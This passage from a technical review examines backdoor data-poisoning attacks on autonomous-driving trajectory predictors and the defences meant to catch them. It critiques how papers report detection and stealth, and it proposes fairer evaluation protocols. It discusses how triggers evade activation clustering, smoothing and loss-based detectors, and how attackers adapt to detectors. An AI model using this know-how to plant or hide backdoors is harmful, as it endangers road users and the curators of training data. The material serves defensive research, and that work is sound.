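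Sorting scenes into groups can also make poisoned ones harder to detect. The braking response used by Messaoud and colleagues never occurs in clean data, so a group for that response might contain only poisoned scenes, leaving no clean scenes to compare them with.

Gradient clipping with noise, which some papers call gradient shaping or DP-SGD, needs no classes. A sample's gradient $g_i$ gives the direction and size of the change to the model that would reduce the error on that sample. For a batch of $B$ samples, the method shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise:

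$$g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

The technique comes from privacy research, where it is used to keep any one person's record from having much effect on the model. But the poisoned scenes all push the model in a similar direction, so limiting each one separately may not reduce their combined effect much.

Smoothing also works without classes. A simple version averages each position with its two neighbours, which removes jitter but leaves most manoeuvres intact. For a car braking at a constant rate $a$, this moves each position by $a\,\Delta t^2/3$. At 5 m/s² and 2 Hz, every position during the braking moves back by the same 42 cm, so the car still brakes at 5 m/s², and only the start and end of the manoeuvre become more gradual.

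The last approach tracks each sample's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, during training. A model may learn poisoned samples unusually fast because the trigger is an easy clue, or unusually slowly because the label contradicts the rest of the scene. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces TellTale, a method based on this idea.

| Method | What it uses or changes | Assumes classes | Flags individual scenes |
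|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | groups of similar activations | yes | yes |
| Spectral signatures | activations far out along one direction | yes | yes |
| Clipping with noise | each scene's influence on the model | no | no |
| Smoothing | the recorded positions | no | no |
| Loss tracking | each scene's loss in every epoch | no | yes |

The missing classes are part of a wider gap in the research. Trajectory prediction is a form of regression, the prediction of numbers instead of classes. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that the robustness of regression models to poisoning "has not been widely studied". The paper's own attack raises a model's overall error and has no trigger.

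### Results on driving attacks

The table shows how often trajectory attacks succeeded with and without a defence. (MMTransformer is another prediction model.)

| Attack and model | Defence | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IMPOSITION*, AgentFormer | activation clustering | 89.46% | 87.43% |
| *IMPOSITION*, AgentFormer | clipping with noise | 89.46% | 85.21% |
| CVPR paper, HiVT | clipping with noise | 91.11% | 88.52% |
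| CVPR paper, MMTransformer | clipping with noise | 78.55% | 73.98% |
| CVPR paper, HiVT | smoothing | 91.11% | 88.39% |

None of these defences stopped an attack. In *IMPOSITION*, clipping with noise also lowered clean accuracy from 92.45% to 83.44%, so it harmed normal predictions more than it harmed the attack. Activation clustering lowered clean accuracy to 89.32%. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues don't explain how they adapted activation clustering to a task without classes, so another researcher couldn't repeat that test exactly.

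Chen and colleagues had more mixed results with their simulated driving agent. When the target response was sudden braking, smoothing reduced the share of triggered runs that failed from 100% to 21%, 24% and 31% on the easy, medium and hard tasks. An unpoisoned agent failed in 0%, 23% and 18% of runs, so smoothing removed almost all of the backdoor's effect on the medium task. When the target response was a left turn, every triggered run still failed after smoothing. Clipping with noise left the failure rate at 100% for both responses.

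Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing works poorly on turns because turns combine steering and speed. A simpler explanation is that averaging makes a stop less abrupt but still leaves a left turn as a left turn. They give no results for the smoothed agents without the trigger, so the successful defence's effect on normal driving is unknown.

### Why attack success is not a detection rate

Neither *IMPOSITION* nor the CVPR paper reports how many poisoned scenes a defence caught. A backdoor can survive the removal of most poisoned scenes, so the 87.43% figure does not show that activation clustering found almost none of them.

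Cleansing can remove most poisoned images and barely weaken the attack. Gao and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a patch as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 99.80% of triggered images at a poisoning rate of 5%, and on 97.12% at 0.5%. A cleansing method that removed 90% of the poisoned images from the 5% dataset would leave a rate of about 0.5%, so attack success would fall by less than 3 percentage points.

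In *IMPOSITION*, the attack's success rate fell by 2 points after activation clustering. The clustering may have caught no poisoned scenes, or caught many but left enough for the backdoor to work. A driving backdoor may need more examples than a patch backdoor does. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 5% to 50%, so their results don't show what would happen if cleansing reduced it to 1% or 0.5%.

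A defence can also reduce attack success without detecting anything. Smoothing and clipping with noise flag no scenes, so they have no hit rate. When a paper reports that an attack survived these defences, the result is evidence about the trained model and doesn't show whether a curator could find the poisoned data.

Another problem is that the 1 m criterion for attack success doesn't separate errors caused by the trigger from other errors, so a defence that makes the model worse in general can keep the measured success high. After clipping with noise, the error of the *IMPOSITION* model grew by at least 0.5 m on 16.56% of clean scenes, and some of those scenes may have passed the 1 m mark without any trigger.

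### The smoothing test in detail

A smoothing test in the supplement to *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* shows the same problem. After smoothing, attack success on HiVT was still 88.39% with the altered road layout as a disguise, compared with 64.12% without it. The researchers conclude that the disguise works and that smoothing is not an effective defence.

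The average errors, apparently in metres, suggest a different reading.

| Training data | Error without trigger | Error with trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| Clean, smoothed | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Poisoned with disguise | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.30% | 91.11% |
| Poisoned with disguise, smoothed | 2.18 | 2.94 | 74.24% | 88.39% |
| Poisoned without disguise, smoothed | 2.41 | 2.61 | 70.67% | 64.12% |

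The trigger added 2.92 m to the average error before smoothing but only 0.76 m afterwards, mainly because the model's error without the trigger had become much larger. Smoothing therefore weakened the backdoor far more than the fall from 91.11% to 88.39% suggests.

The supplement attributes most of the lost clean accuracy to smoothing, but its calculation has no clear meaning because it mixes two different measures. It starts with the 21.06-point drop in clean accuracy, which is the share of acceptable predictions. It then subtracts the 18.18% relative rise in the clean model's error after smoothing, and concludes that the poisoned model is only 2.88% below its potential. In comparable units, smoothing added 0.12 m to the clean model's error and 1.43 m to the poisoned model's. Anyone who knew roughly how well HiVT normally performs would notice an error of 2.18 m.

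The evidence for the disguise is also incomplete. The table in the supplement has no result for the undisguised attack before smoothing. Success without the disguise may have been well below 91.11% from the start, in which case smoothing caused only part of the difference. (The table also gives the fall from 91.11% to 64.12% as 24.73 points, although it is 26.99.)

### What a t-SNE plot can't show

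The 2023 and 2024 papers both argue that methods based on activations can't detect their attacks, and both support this with a plot. They took the activations of clean and poisoned scenes and used t-SNE, a standard visualisation technique, to draw each scene as a dot on a plane. The two kinds of dots overlapped. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues conclude that activation clustering "and the rest of the latent space-based defences are not effective" against *IMPOSITION*. (The latent space is the space of the model's activations.)

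The plot can't support that conclusion. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together while reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. A difference that affects only a few dimensions may barely change which scenes are neighbours.

Suppose each scene has 256 activations that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning shifts one of them by 4. The average squared distance is 512 between two clean scenes and 528 between a clean scene and a poisoned one. Squared distances have a standard deviation of about 45, so the extra 16 has little effect on which scenes are nearest neighbours. If 5% of the scenes are poisoned, most of a poisoned scene's nearest neighbours are clean, and its dot will probably lie among theirs.

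Yet the two kinds of scenes are easy to separate. A threshold on the shifted activation would catch 95% of poisoned scenes and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. Spectral signatures could find that activation without labelled examples, because poisoning raises its variance from 1 to about 1.8 while the variance of the other activations stays at 1.

Gao and colleagues made a t-SNE plot of the losses from CIFAR-10, and the poisoned samples were scattered among the clean ones. When they processed the same losses and plotted them again, the poisoned samples formed a separate, dense region. The processing only rearranged and compressed the losses, so the difference must have already existed in the original losses, even though the first plot didn't show it.

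A better test is to train a classifier on the full activations. The researchers know which scenes they poisoned, so they can train it on half of those and an equal number of clean scenes, then test it on the other half and as many new clean scenes. As before, all scenes from the same recording should go in either the training set or the test set. With 800 poisoned and 800 clean test scenes, an area under the ROC curve of 0.50 would have a margin of error of about 0.03 if the scenes were independent. The researchers should try both a linear classifier and a small neural network on several layers of the model, and include control scenes.

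If every classifier performs at chance, this is good evidence that the activations contain little usable information about the poisoning. If one can separate the poisoned scenes from the clean ones, the claim that they are inseparable is wrong. A curator might still miss the poisoned scenes, because a curator has no labelled examples of the attack. The researchers would then have to run activation clustering and spectral signatures without the labels and count how many poisoned scenes each method catches.

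The model matters too, because samples that overlap in one model's activations may be far apart in another's. In the supplement to *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, the plot comes from AgentFormer, but the defence results are for HiVT.

### TellTale

TellTale looks like the most promising method for trajectory prediction because it needs neither classes nor trusted samples. Gao and colleagues presented it at NDSS, a security conference. The "trajectory" in the paper's full title is the path of a sample's loss over time. None of the tests use driving trajectories, and the closest data they use are photographs of German traffic signs.

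The curator first trains a model on the suspect data in the usual way and records every sample's loss after each epoch, or pass through the data. The curator then discards the epochs before the loss on a validation set levels off. In one CIFAR-10 test with 120 epochs, this left epoch 93 onwards. A small neural network compresses each remaining series of losses, and a Fourier transform converts the result into amplitudes, which describe how strongly the values rise and fall, and phases, which describe when they do.

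The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups samples that have enough close neighbours and treats the rest as outliers. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. This matters because most datasets are clean. When Gao and colleagues ran k-means with two clusters on a clean dataset, it flagged 51% of the samples.

According to the abstract, detection accuracy (here, the hit rate) is at least 95.52% and the false alarm rate is at most 0.61% in all evaluations. Several of the paper's own results miss those limits.

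| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch trigger | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus (a clean-label attack) | 95.52% or 96.00% | 0.61% |
| ImageNet, trigger that works on one class | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Spoken digits | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Short questions (text) | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Age from photographs of faces | 100% | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10, attack that hides in the activations | 95.33% | 1.97% |
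| CIFAR-10 without poisoning | – | 1.24% |

These are still very good results, but the Narcissus test used only 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 training set. TellTale caught 24 of them, a hit rate of 96% with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to nearly 100%. It also flagged about 305 clean images, a false alarm rate of 0.61%, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned.

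The claim about regression depends entirely on the age test. Gao and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 1% of the 4,113 training photographs and changed their age labels to 50. TellTale found all of the roughly 41 poisoned photographs. This was an easy case because the trigger and the false label were the same every time. In a poisoned driving scene, the trigger is a manoeuvre that may vary, and the false label is a path of twelve positions that depends on the road and the car's speed.

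TellTale could be less reliable on driving data for two reasons. Many prediction models output several candidate paths and train only the one closest to the truth, so a scene's loss may jump when a different candidate becomes the closest. DBSCAN also needs a distance below which two samples count as neighbours. Gao and colleagues set it to 5, but a suitable value depends on the scale of the data, and a curator without trusted samples could not easily check it.

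Rare but genuine driving may cause false alarms here as well. In a test with WaNet, the image-warping attack, TellTale wrongly flagged 104 clean images, and the trained model had misclassified 61 of them. TellTale seems to flag samples that are hard for the model to learn, which in driving data probably include emergency stops.

Gao and colleagues report hits and false alarms but don't retrain their models on the cleansed data, so they don't show whether the missed images could still implant a backdoor. Against WaNet, TellTale missed 67 of the 2,500 poisoned images. Gao and colleagues note that 40 of these didn't produce the attacker's response in the backdoored model, but the other 27 did, and Narcissus needed only 25 images to work. WaNet is a much weaker attack at low poisoning rates, so 27 images are probably too few, but only retraining would confirm it.

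### Several attacks at once, and newer methods

A large dataset may contain more than one backdoor, from different attackers or from one attacker who wants a backup. Alex and colleagues put up to seven attacks into the same image dataset. The model learned all of them, and its clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Combining attacks could also make them more effective. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger failed on its own but succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside the others.

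Existing defences did badly in this setting. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures was the best defence that preserved clean accuracy, but three attacks evaded it completely, plausibly because its outlier score uses only one direction per class and a second backdoor may shift the activations in a different direction. Activation clustering has a similar weakness because it removes only one of two clusters.

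Alex and colleagues' own method, BaDLoss, compares each sample's losses over the first 30% of training with those of 250 samples known to be clean. It removes the 40% of the dataset whose losses differ most from those of their 50 nearest clean examples, then trains a new model. With several attacks present, average attack success fell to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. The table gives average results for datasets that each contain only one attack.

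| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.89% | 79.20% | 97.63% | 74.41% |
| Activation clustering | 92.19% | 66.25% | 97.30% | 59.50% |
| Spectral signatures | 91.13% | 21.69% | 97.17% | 50.87% |
| BaDLoss | 85.05% | 4.02% | 94.65% | 32.70% |

Alex and colleagues chose the settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them on GTSRB, where spectral signatures and BaDLoss were much less effective. If results change this much between two sets of photographs, they are weak evidence about trajectory data. Results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Activation clustering reduced one attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 99.97% to 0.63% but left two others above 99.8%. A driving attack that survives activation clustering may therefore have survived only a weak defence.

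In nuScenes at a 5% poisoning rate, removing 40% of the data with BaDLoss would discard nearly 12,900 scenes, including 37% of the clean ones even if it caught every poisoned scene. Alex and colleagues warn that removal may disproportionately affect rare classes, which in driving data would be rare manoeuvres. BaDLoss uses only losses, so it could in principle run on a regression task, but they tested it only on image classification.

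A newer method handles unusual genuine samples more carefully. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start with a model trained on the suspect data and 30 trusted samples per class. For each suspect sample, they find the mixture of trusted activations $h_j^r$ from the same class that comes closest to its own activations $h_i$, and keep what is left over:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

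The method looks for many remainders $r_i$ that point in the same direction, which would suggest a shared trigger. A large remainder alone isn't suspicious, because 30 samples can't represent every normal variation. Comparing directions could help with driving data, where the remainders of genuine emergency manoeuvres might all be large but point in different directions.

Across twelve attacks and three image datasets, Yang and colleagues report average hit rates above 99.5% and false alarm rates below 2%. Retraining on the cleansed data brought average attack success below 1% and left clean accuracy within 0.3 points of what perfect removal would give. They evaluated only attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence. The method assumes one target class, which it finds by comparing the classes. For trajectories, a curator would need to replace the classes with groups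 of manoeuvres and collect trusted examples for each group.

### How to report a cleansing test

Yang and colleagues' combination of measurements is worth copying in driving research. The evaluator runs the cleansing method, counts the poisoned and clean scenes it flags, removes all flagged scenes, and trains a new model from scratch. Fine-tuning the old model isn't enough, because its backdoor may survive. The evaluator then measures the new model's clean accuracy and attack success.

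Those results are hard to interpret without some comparisons, each of which needs its own trained model.

| Training data | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Clean | normal performance |
| Poisoned | strength of the attack without a defence |
| Poisoned, after cleansing | effect of the method |
| Poisoned, minus exactly the poisoned scenes | best possible result |
| Poisoned, minus the same number of random scenes | effect of simply having less data |
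| Clean, after cleansing | cost to a curator whose data was never poisoned |

The last comparison, running the method on clean data, is easy to forget. Gao and colleagues ran ASSET, a competing method, on a clean copy of CIFAR-10, and it flagged 37% of the images. A curator who relied on ASSET might accuse honest suppliers of poisoning the data.

The evaluator should train each model several times with different random seeds, because a change of 2 or 3 points in attack success may just be normal variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran every detection test ten times. For trajectory prediction, the evaluator should also publish the average errors in metres and apply the 1 m success criterion to scenes without the trigger. If 20% of those scenes meet it, an attack success rate of 60% overstates the trigger's effect.

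Smoothing and clipping don't flag scenes, so for methods like these the evaluator should leave the hit rate blank and present the result as a test of the backdoor. For methods that flag scenes, the evaluator should report false alarms the same way as for an anomaly detector, and test each method both with standard settings and tuned to the attack.

Measuring attack success at several low poisoning rates without any defence would also help. A method with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would reduce a 5% poisoning rate in nuScenes to about 0.55%, or 161 of the 29,209 remaining scenes. Without results at such low rates, nobody can tell whether 161 poisoned scenes are enough to keep the backdoor working.

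## Comparing the stealth of different attacks fairly

Researchers often claim that their new attack is stealthier than earlier ones. Such a comparison can mislead even if its numbers are all correct, because the attacks may differ in their reviewers, poisoning rates or strength. Researchers also disagree about what to measure.

### Four ways to measure stealth

Once an evaluator has specified the reviewer, the clean data and the poisoning rate, a hit rate is no more subjective than any other measurement. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz et al., CVPR) calls stealthiness subjective and dependent on the application in its supplement. Stealthiness does depend on the application, since a LiDAR scan and a Python function need different tests.

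*Hide and Seek* (Liu et al.) calls user studies "the golden standard". They are the most direct test because most stealth claims are about what people notice. But user studies are slow, and their results depend on who takes part. People also miss some faults that a program finds easily.

Similarity scores take little compute and are reproducible. For trajectories, the closest equivalent is how far the attacker moved the path. These scores help an attacker choose between edits, but a curator can't calculate them without the original data.

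An advantage of testing attacks against defences is that a curator might use those defences. But an attack can still work even if the defence finds most of the poisoned scenes. The results also go out of date, because a better defence can make an old attack easier to catch even though its data hasn't changed.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) separate "latent stealthiness" from "footprints" instead of defining stealth by the defences an attack evades. Latent stealthiness is how hard a backdoor is to detect by any means, and it can't be observed. Footprints are measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour. They looked for footprints in the images, the model's activations and its parameters. The table gives one measure of each kind of footprint for five attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

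| Attack | Attack success | Image: PSNR (higher is quieter) | Activations: DSWD (lower is quieter) | Parameters: UCLC (lower is quieter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 99.8% | 40.5 | 1.91 | 9.42 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 98.5% | 31.5 | 1.83 | 6.33 |
| Grond (faint noise, clean labels) | 92.9% | 30.7 | 1.82 | 3.60 |
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 25.8 | 2.01 | 6.59 |
| DFST (change of style) | 100% | 14.0 | 2.26 | 6.16 |

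DSWD measures how far apart the activations for triggered and clean images are. UCLC measures how strongly a single channel of the network can amplify its input. BppAttack is the quietest attack by PSNR and the loudest by UCLC. (An unpoisoned model has a UCLC of 6.09. Tajalli and colleagues count Grond's much lower value as quiet, but a value that far from normal could also attract attention.)

### Whether one score could combine them

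A weighted average of these three measures could put BppAttack first or last, depending on the weights. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports a similar conflict. It found no positive correlation between how hard image triggers are to see and how similarly the model processes poisoned and clean images. BadNets was easy to see but scored well on the second measure, while Ftrojan was practically invisible but scored worst on it.

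An average of the metrics also has no clear meaning for a curator, because decibels of PSNR and units of DSWD have no common scale. Hit rates can be compared across checks if every check has the same false alarm rate. A curator who runs several checks can flag a scene if any of them flags it, and the hit rate of the whole set is then a reasonable single score.

The evaluator has to fix the false alarm rate for the whole set of checks. Three independent checks that each flag 5% of clean scenes would together flag 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each check can flag only about 1.7%. The resulting score applies only to those checks, so the evaluator should also publish the hit rate of each one. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a careful annotator or a speed limit check caught the attack.

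### What has to be equal

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. (SoK is short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys in security research.) Only nine reported any results on the attacks' stealth. Poisoning rates of 1% and 5% were the most common, but some papers used 0.5% or 20%.

Matching the poisoning rate isn't always possible. An attacker who can't change labels usually poisons only samples of the target class. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally large classes, so poisoning every image in one class reaches a rate of only 1%. In such cases, the evaluator can compare the attacks at the highest rate that both can reach. For driving data, the rate should cover every scene the attacker supplies, including the near-miss scenes that Chen and colleagues added to their attack.

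Comparing two attacks at the same poisoning rate hides a real advantage if one of them needs fewer poisoned scenes. Suppose attack C works at a poisoning rate of 1% and reviewers catch 40% of its poisoned scenes, while attack D needs 5% and reviewers catch 20%. C's scenes are easier to recognise, but a curator would have to inspect about 1,150 random scenes for a 99% chance of catching one, compared with about 460 for D. A fair comparison reports both the share of poisoned scenes that reviewers catch and the number of random scenes a curator would have to inspect to be likely to catch one.

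The clean scenes should also be the same for both attacks. Messaoud and colleagues tested their attack on nuScenes at 2 Hz, while most results in the CVPR paper come from Argoverse at 10 Hz. Because of noise, the same acceleration limit would have different false alarm rates on the two datasets. Comparing these attacks would require running both on one dataset.

Attacks can rank differently for stealth depending on whether reviewers have clean images for comparison. In *Hide and Seek*, when participants had the original beside the altered image, they caught 62.0% of images with noise from attacks on finished models and 72.9% of images with a filter, warp or other change to the whole picture. Without any clean images for reference, they caught only 53.7% of images with whole-picture changes, which was then the stealthiest category in the study.

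Detectors also need the same information and clean data for each attack. Gao and colleagues note that the spectral signatures method needs the poisoning rate to set its cut-off, and that most methods for finding poisoned training samples need some clean data. If an evaluator gives a detector the exact poisoning rate for one attack and a rough guess for another, the results aren't comparable. Detectors that use a model's activations must also be tested on the same model for each attack. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by their footprints in the activations. The rankings from two convolutional networks agreed fairly well (Kendall's τ of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but τ between one of them and a transformer was only 0.35.

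A comparison can also mistakenly match one attack's poisoned training samples against another's triggered test inputs. In the same study, the Narcissus attack's training images had a PSNR of 24.2 dB on CIFAR-10, while its triggered test images had 14.9 dB because the attack uses a stronger trigger after training. Only the training samples matter to a curator, so an evaluator should compare those samples for both attacks.

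The easiest way to keep all these conditions equal is to run every attack against every defence in one experiment. Another *SoK* paper (2025) did this for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in eight settings, or 2,040 combinations. No comparable benchmark for poisoned trajectory data seems to exist.

Abad and colleagues ran a smaller set of defences on three image datasets, at poisoning rates from 0% to 20%. Results on small images often didn't carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset, only Metasift removed the backdoors and kept clean accuracy reasonably high, at roughly 66% to 80%. They recommend testing attacks that are stealthy in different ways instead of many similar ones, and they describe Grond as stealthy in all spaces. Tajalli, one of Abad's co-authors, later found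 with other colleagues that Grond's footprint in the activations on CIFAR-10 was nearly as large as BadNets'. Evaluators should therefore remeasure each attack's stealth instead of relying on its reputation.

### When the weaker attack looks stealthier

In an invented example, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches 20% of attack A's poisoned scenes and 40% of attack B's. This doesn't establish that A is stealthier, because A succeeds on only 55% of triggered scenes and B on 90%, and a weaker attack can make smaller changes to the data. The evaluator therefore runs both attacks at four strengths, keeping the poisoning rate the same throughout.

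| Strength of the trigger | A: success | A: hit rate | B: success | B: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 30% | 10% | 35% | 7% |
| Low | 55% | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Medium | 75% | 38% | 78% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 62% | 90% | 40% |

The researchers compared A at low strength with B at high strength. A plot of the hit rate against attack success puts A's curve above B's wherever both have results, so B is stealthier at the same success rate. At 90% success, the detector catches 62% of A's scenes and 40% of B's. At 55%, it catches 20% of A's and about 13% of B's (interpolated).

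The curves could also cross, in which case which attack is stealthier would depend on how much success the attacker needs. The comparison is valid only over the range of success rates that both attacks can reach. The evaluator should also show the uncertainty, because a hit rate of 20% measured on 200 independent scenes has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

Tajalli and colleagues report an extreme case. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, BppAttack succeeded on 73.6% of triggered images at a poisoning rate of 5% and had a DSWD of 1.34. At 0.3%, its DSWD fell about thirtyfold to 0.040, but its success rate fell to 1.02%. The trigger was no harder to see, but the model had barely learned a backdoor, so there was little reason to expect it to treat triggered images differently. They advise against reading a small footprint as stealth if the attack failed.

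Messaoud and colleagues tested two target responses in driving, which can be roughly compared in the same way. At a poisoning rate of 5%, their combined braking-and-position trigger raised the average error from 3.5 m to 6.7 m when the target response was braking, and to 4.6 m when it was a right turn. The off-road check catches an estimated 45% of the false right turns and almost none of the false stops. Braking therefore looks both stronger and stealthier, at least against this check. But a sudden stop may put a car further from its recorded path than a right turn does, so some of the difference in error may reflect the choice of response rather than how reliably the trigger works.

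Two attacks with the same average success rate can also differ in where they succeed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, study attacks that make a model fail on chosen test samples. They argue that averages over random targets obscure the worst case, and that evaluators should look at the samples hardest to poison. An attack on trajectory prediction with 80% success might work equally well everywhere, or might always work on straight roads and never at junctions. Matching two attacks' success rates separately for each type of road would show the difference.

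### Control scenes and matched clean scenes

The scenes an attacker chooses to poison can look unusual even before the attacker edits them. In the CVPR paper, the attacker chooses the scenes with the largest gradients, which would change the model most during training. The model probably predicts these scenes badly, as with sharp turns and sudden stops. If an evaluator compares them with random clean scenes, a detector may get a high hit rate by recognising difficult traffic rather than the attacker's edits.

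An evaluator can separate these effects by running the detector on several groups. The rates in the table are invented.

| Group | Scenes flagged |
|---|---|
| Random clean scenes | 5% |
| Clean scenes chosen by the attacker's rule | 14% |
| Scenes chosen by the same rule and harmlessly edited | 22% |
| Poisoned scenes | 30% |
| Clean scenes with genuine emergency manoeuvres | 26% |

The detector flags poisoned scenes 25 percentage points more often than random clean ones. The choice of scenes accounts for 9 of those points, traces of editing for 8, and the poisoning itself for the remaining 8. All 25 points help a curator find poisoned scenes, but an attacker could remove the 9 from scene choice by choosing scenes at random, and perhaps the 8 from editing by using better tools. In the last row, the detector flags genuine emergencies almost as often as poisoned scenes, so it would be a poor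 way to decide which rare manoeuvres to delete.

To get a well-matched clean group, the evaluator can use the attacker's rule to select twice as many scenes as the test needs, then poison a random half and leave the other half alone.

Harmless edits should resemble the poisoned ones as closely as possible. The attack in the CVPR paper bends the road, and the published settings would move a lane sideways by up to 11.5 m and back over about 67 m. A suitable control scene would have the same bend, and every vehicle's path would follow it, but there would be no trigger and no false future. If reviewers flag these control scenes as often as poisoned ones, they are noticing the odd road and not the trigger.

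Choosing scenes at random would make the attack less successful. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the success rate fell from 91.11% to 86.12% for HiVT and from 89.24% to 70.69% for another model, LaneGCN. The results at higher poisoning rates are unreliable because the paper prints the same sixteen success rates in two tables. One table covers one to four attacking vehicles, and the other covers poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The first row should match because it describes the same experiment in both tables, but the other twelve values almost certainly shouldn't.

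### Adaptive tests

An attack that survives three defences might be caught by a fourth. In statistical terms, if $P$ is the distribution of poisoned scenes and $Q$ that of clean ones, then

$$\max_{\text{all detectors}}\left(\text{hit rate} - \text{false alarm rate}\right) = \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A detector with a hit rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 5% shows that TV is at least 0.40. A detector that does no better than chance shows only that TV is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions. TV could therefore be close to 1 no matter how many detectors fail.

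In slow traffic, for example, the braking trigger of Messaoud and colleagues passes the simpler physical checks. But a program that looks for its fixed 7:5:3:1 pattern should catch nearly all the braking cars with few false alarms, so the total variation distance is probably close to 1.

An adaptive test includes the search for a better detector in the evaluation. The evaluator gives one team half of the poisoned scenes, or a description of the trigger, to build a detector, then tests that detector on the other half. A second team then gets the detector and changes the attack to avoid it. After every change, the evaluator retrains the prediction model and measures attack success again, because the easiest way to avoid a detector is often to weaken the attack. The evaluator adds the result to the same plot of hit rate against attack success as the original attack.

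Both attacks in a comparison should get the same tuning effort. Researchers may spend months tuning their own attack but run a rival's with its default settings. Giving each attack the same number of tuning runs would remove some of the advantage this gives their own.

For about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, researchers had considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. This seems inconsistent with the paper's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defences that way. Messaoud and colleagues did not test their defences against such an attacker, and warn that stronger attacks may get around these defences.

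Before using a defence to support a claim of stealth, an evaluator should also check that it can catch a crude attack on the same data, such as one with a car that jumps 40 m sideways. If the crude attack survives, the defence can't distinguish a stealthy attack from an obvious one. In one of Abad and colleagues' tests, for example, a defence called compatibility clustering left BadNets, an attack that uses a plain visible patch, with a success rate of 93.8%, so surviving that defence would not be evidence that a new attack is stealthy.

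### How thresholds shape a claim

Researchers who choose thresholds after seeing the results can usually find some that suit their claim. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a study of poisoned text in a system that answers questions about construction regulations, warns that the freedom to choose which comparison to report could make almost any defence look effective. It scores every answer against rules fixed beforehand. Freedom to choose comparisons can also make an attack look stealthy. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons of two equally stealthy attacks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level.

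In the CVPR paper, the thresholds of 0.5 m for clean accuracy and 1 m for attack success hide large differences. The table shows the results for TNT, a prediction model, when the attacker developed the poison on each of three surrogates, which are models the attacker uses without access to the victim's. The errors are average displacement errors (ADE), and an unpoisoned TNT has an error of 0.95 m.

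| Surrogate | Error without trigger | Error with trigger | Difference | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMTransformer | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 2.47 m | 92.01% | 90.74% |
| LaneGCN | 1.32 m | 2.76 m | 1.44 m | 89.46% | 87.39% |
| HiVT | 2.09 m | 2.83 m | 0.74 m | 73.16% | 88.22% |

With HiVT as the surrogate, TNT's error on ordinary scenes more than doubled. Even if it grew by almost 0.5 m on every scene that counts towards the clean accuracy of 73.16%, the average growth on the remaining 26.84% would have to be

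$$\frac{1.14 - 0.7316 \times 0.5}{0.2684} \approx 2.9 \text{ m}$$

On more than a quarter of ordinary scenes, the forecast got worse by about 3 m or more on average, which is most of a lane's width. Anyone who tested this model before using it would notice. Yet Pourkeshavarz and colleagues cite the generally high accuracy on clean data as evidence that the attack is unnoticeable across all models.

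Attack success barely changes between the three surrogates, although the trigger adds more than three times as much error with MMTransformer as with HiVT. Many of the successes with HiVT may come from the damage that the poisoning did to all predictions rather than from the trigger. An evaluator who matched these attacks on success alone would treat them as equally strong.

The choice between ADE and FDE can matter as much as the threshold. For the LaPred model on nuScenes, the attack succeeded on 76.98% of scenes by ADE and 93.12% by FDE, with a 1 m threshold for both. Errors usually grow towards the end of a forecast, so FDE exceeds the threshold more easily.

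The supplement does test other thresholds.

| Threshold for clean accuracy | Clean accuracy | Threshold for attack success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 96.04% | 1 m | 95.30% |
| 0.5 m | 91.11% | 1.5 m | 93.66% |
| 0.25 m | 84.51% | 2 m | 89.18% |

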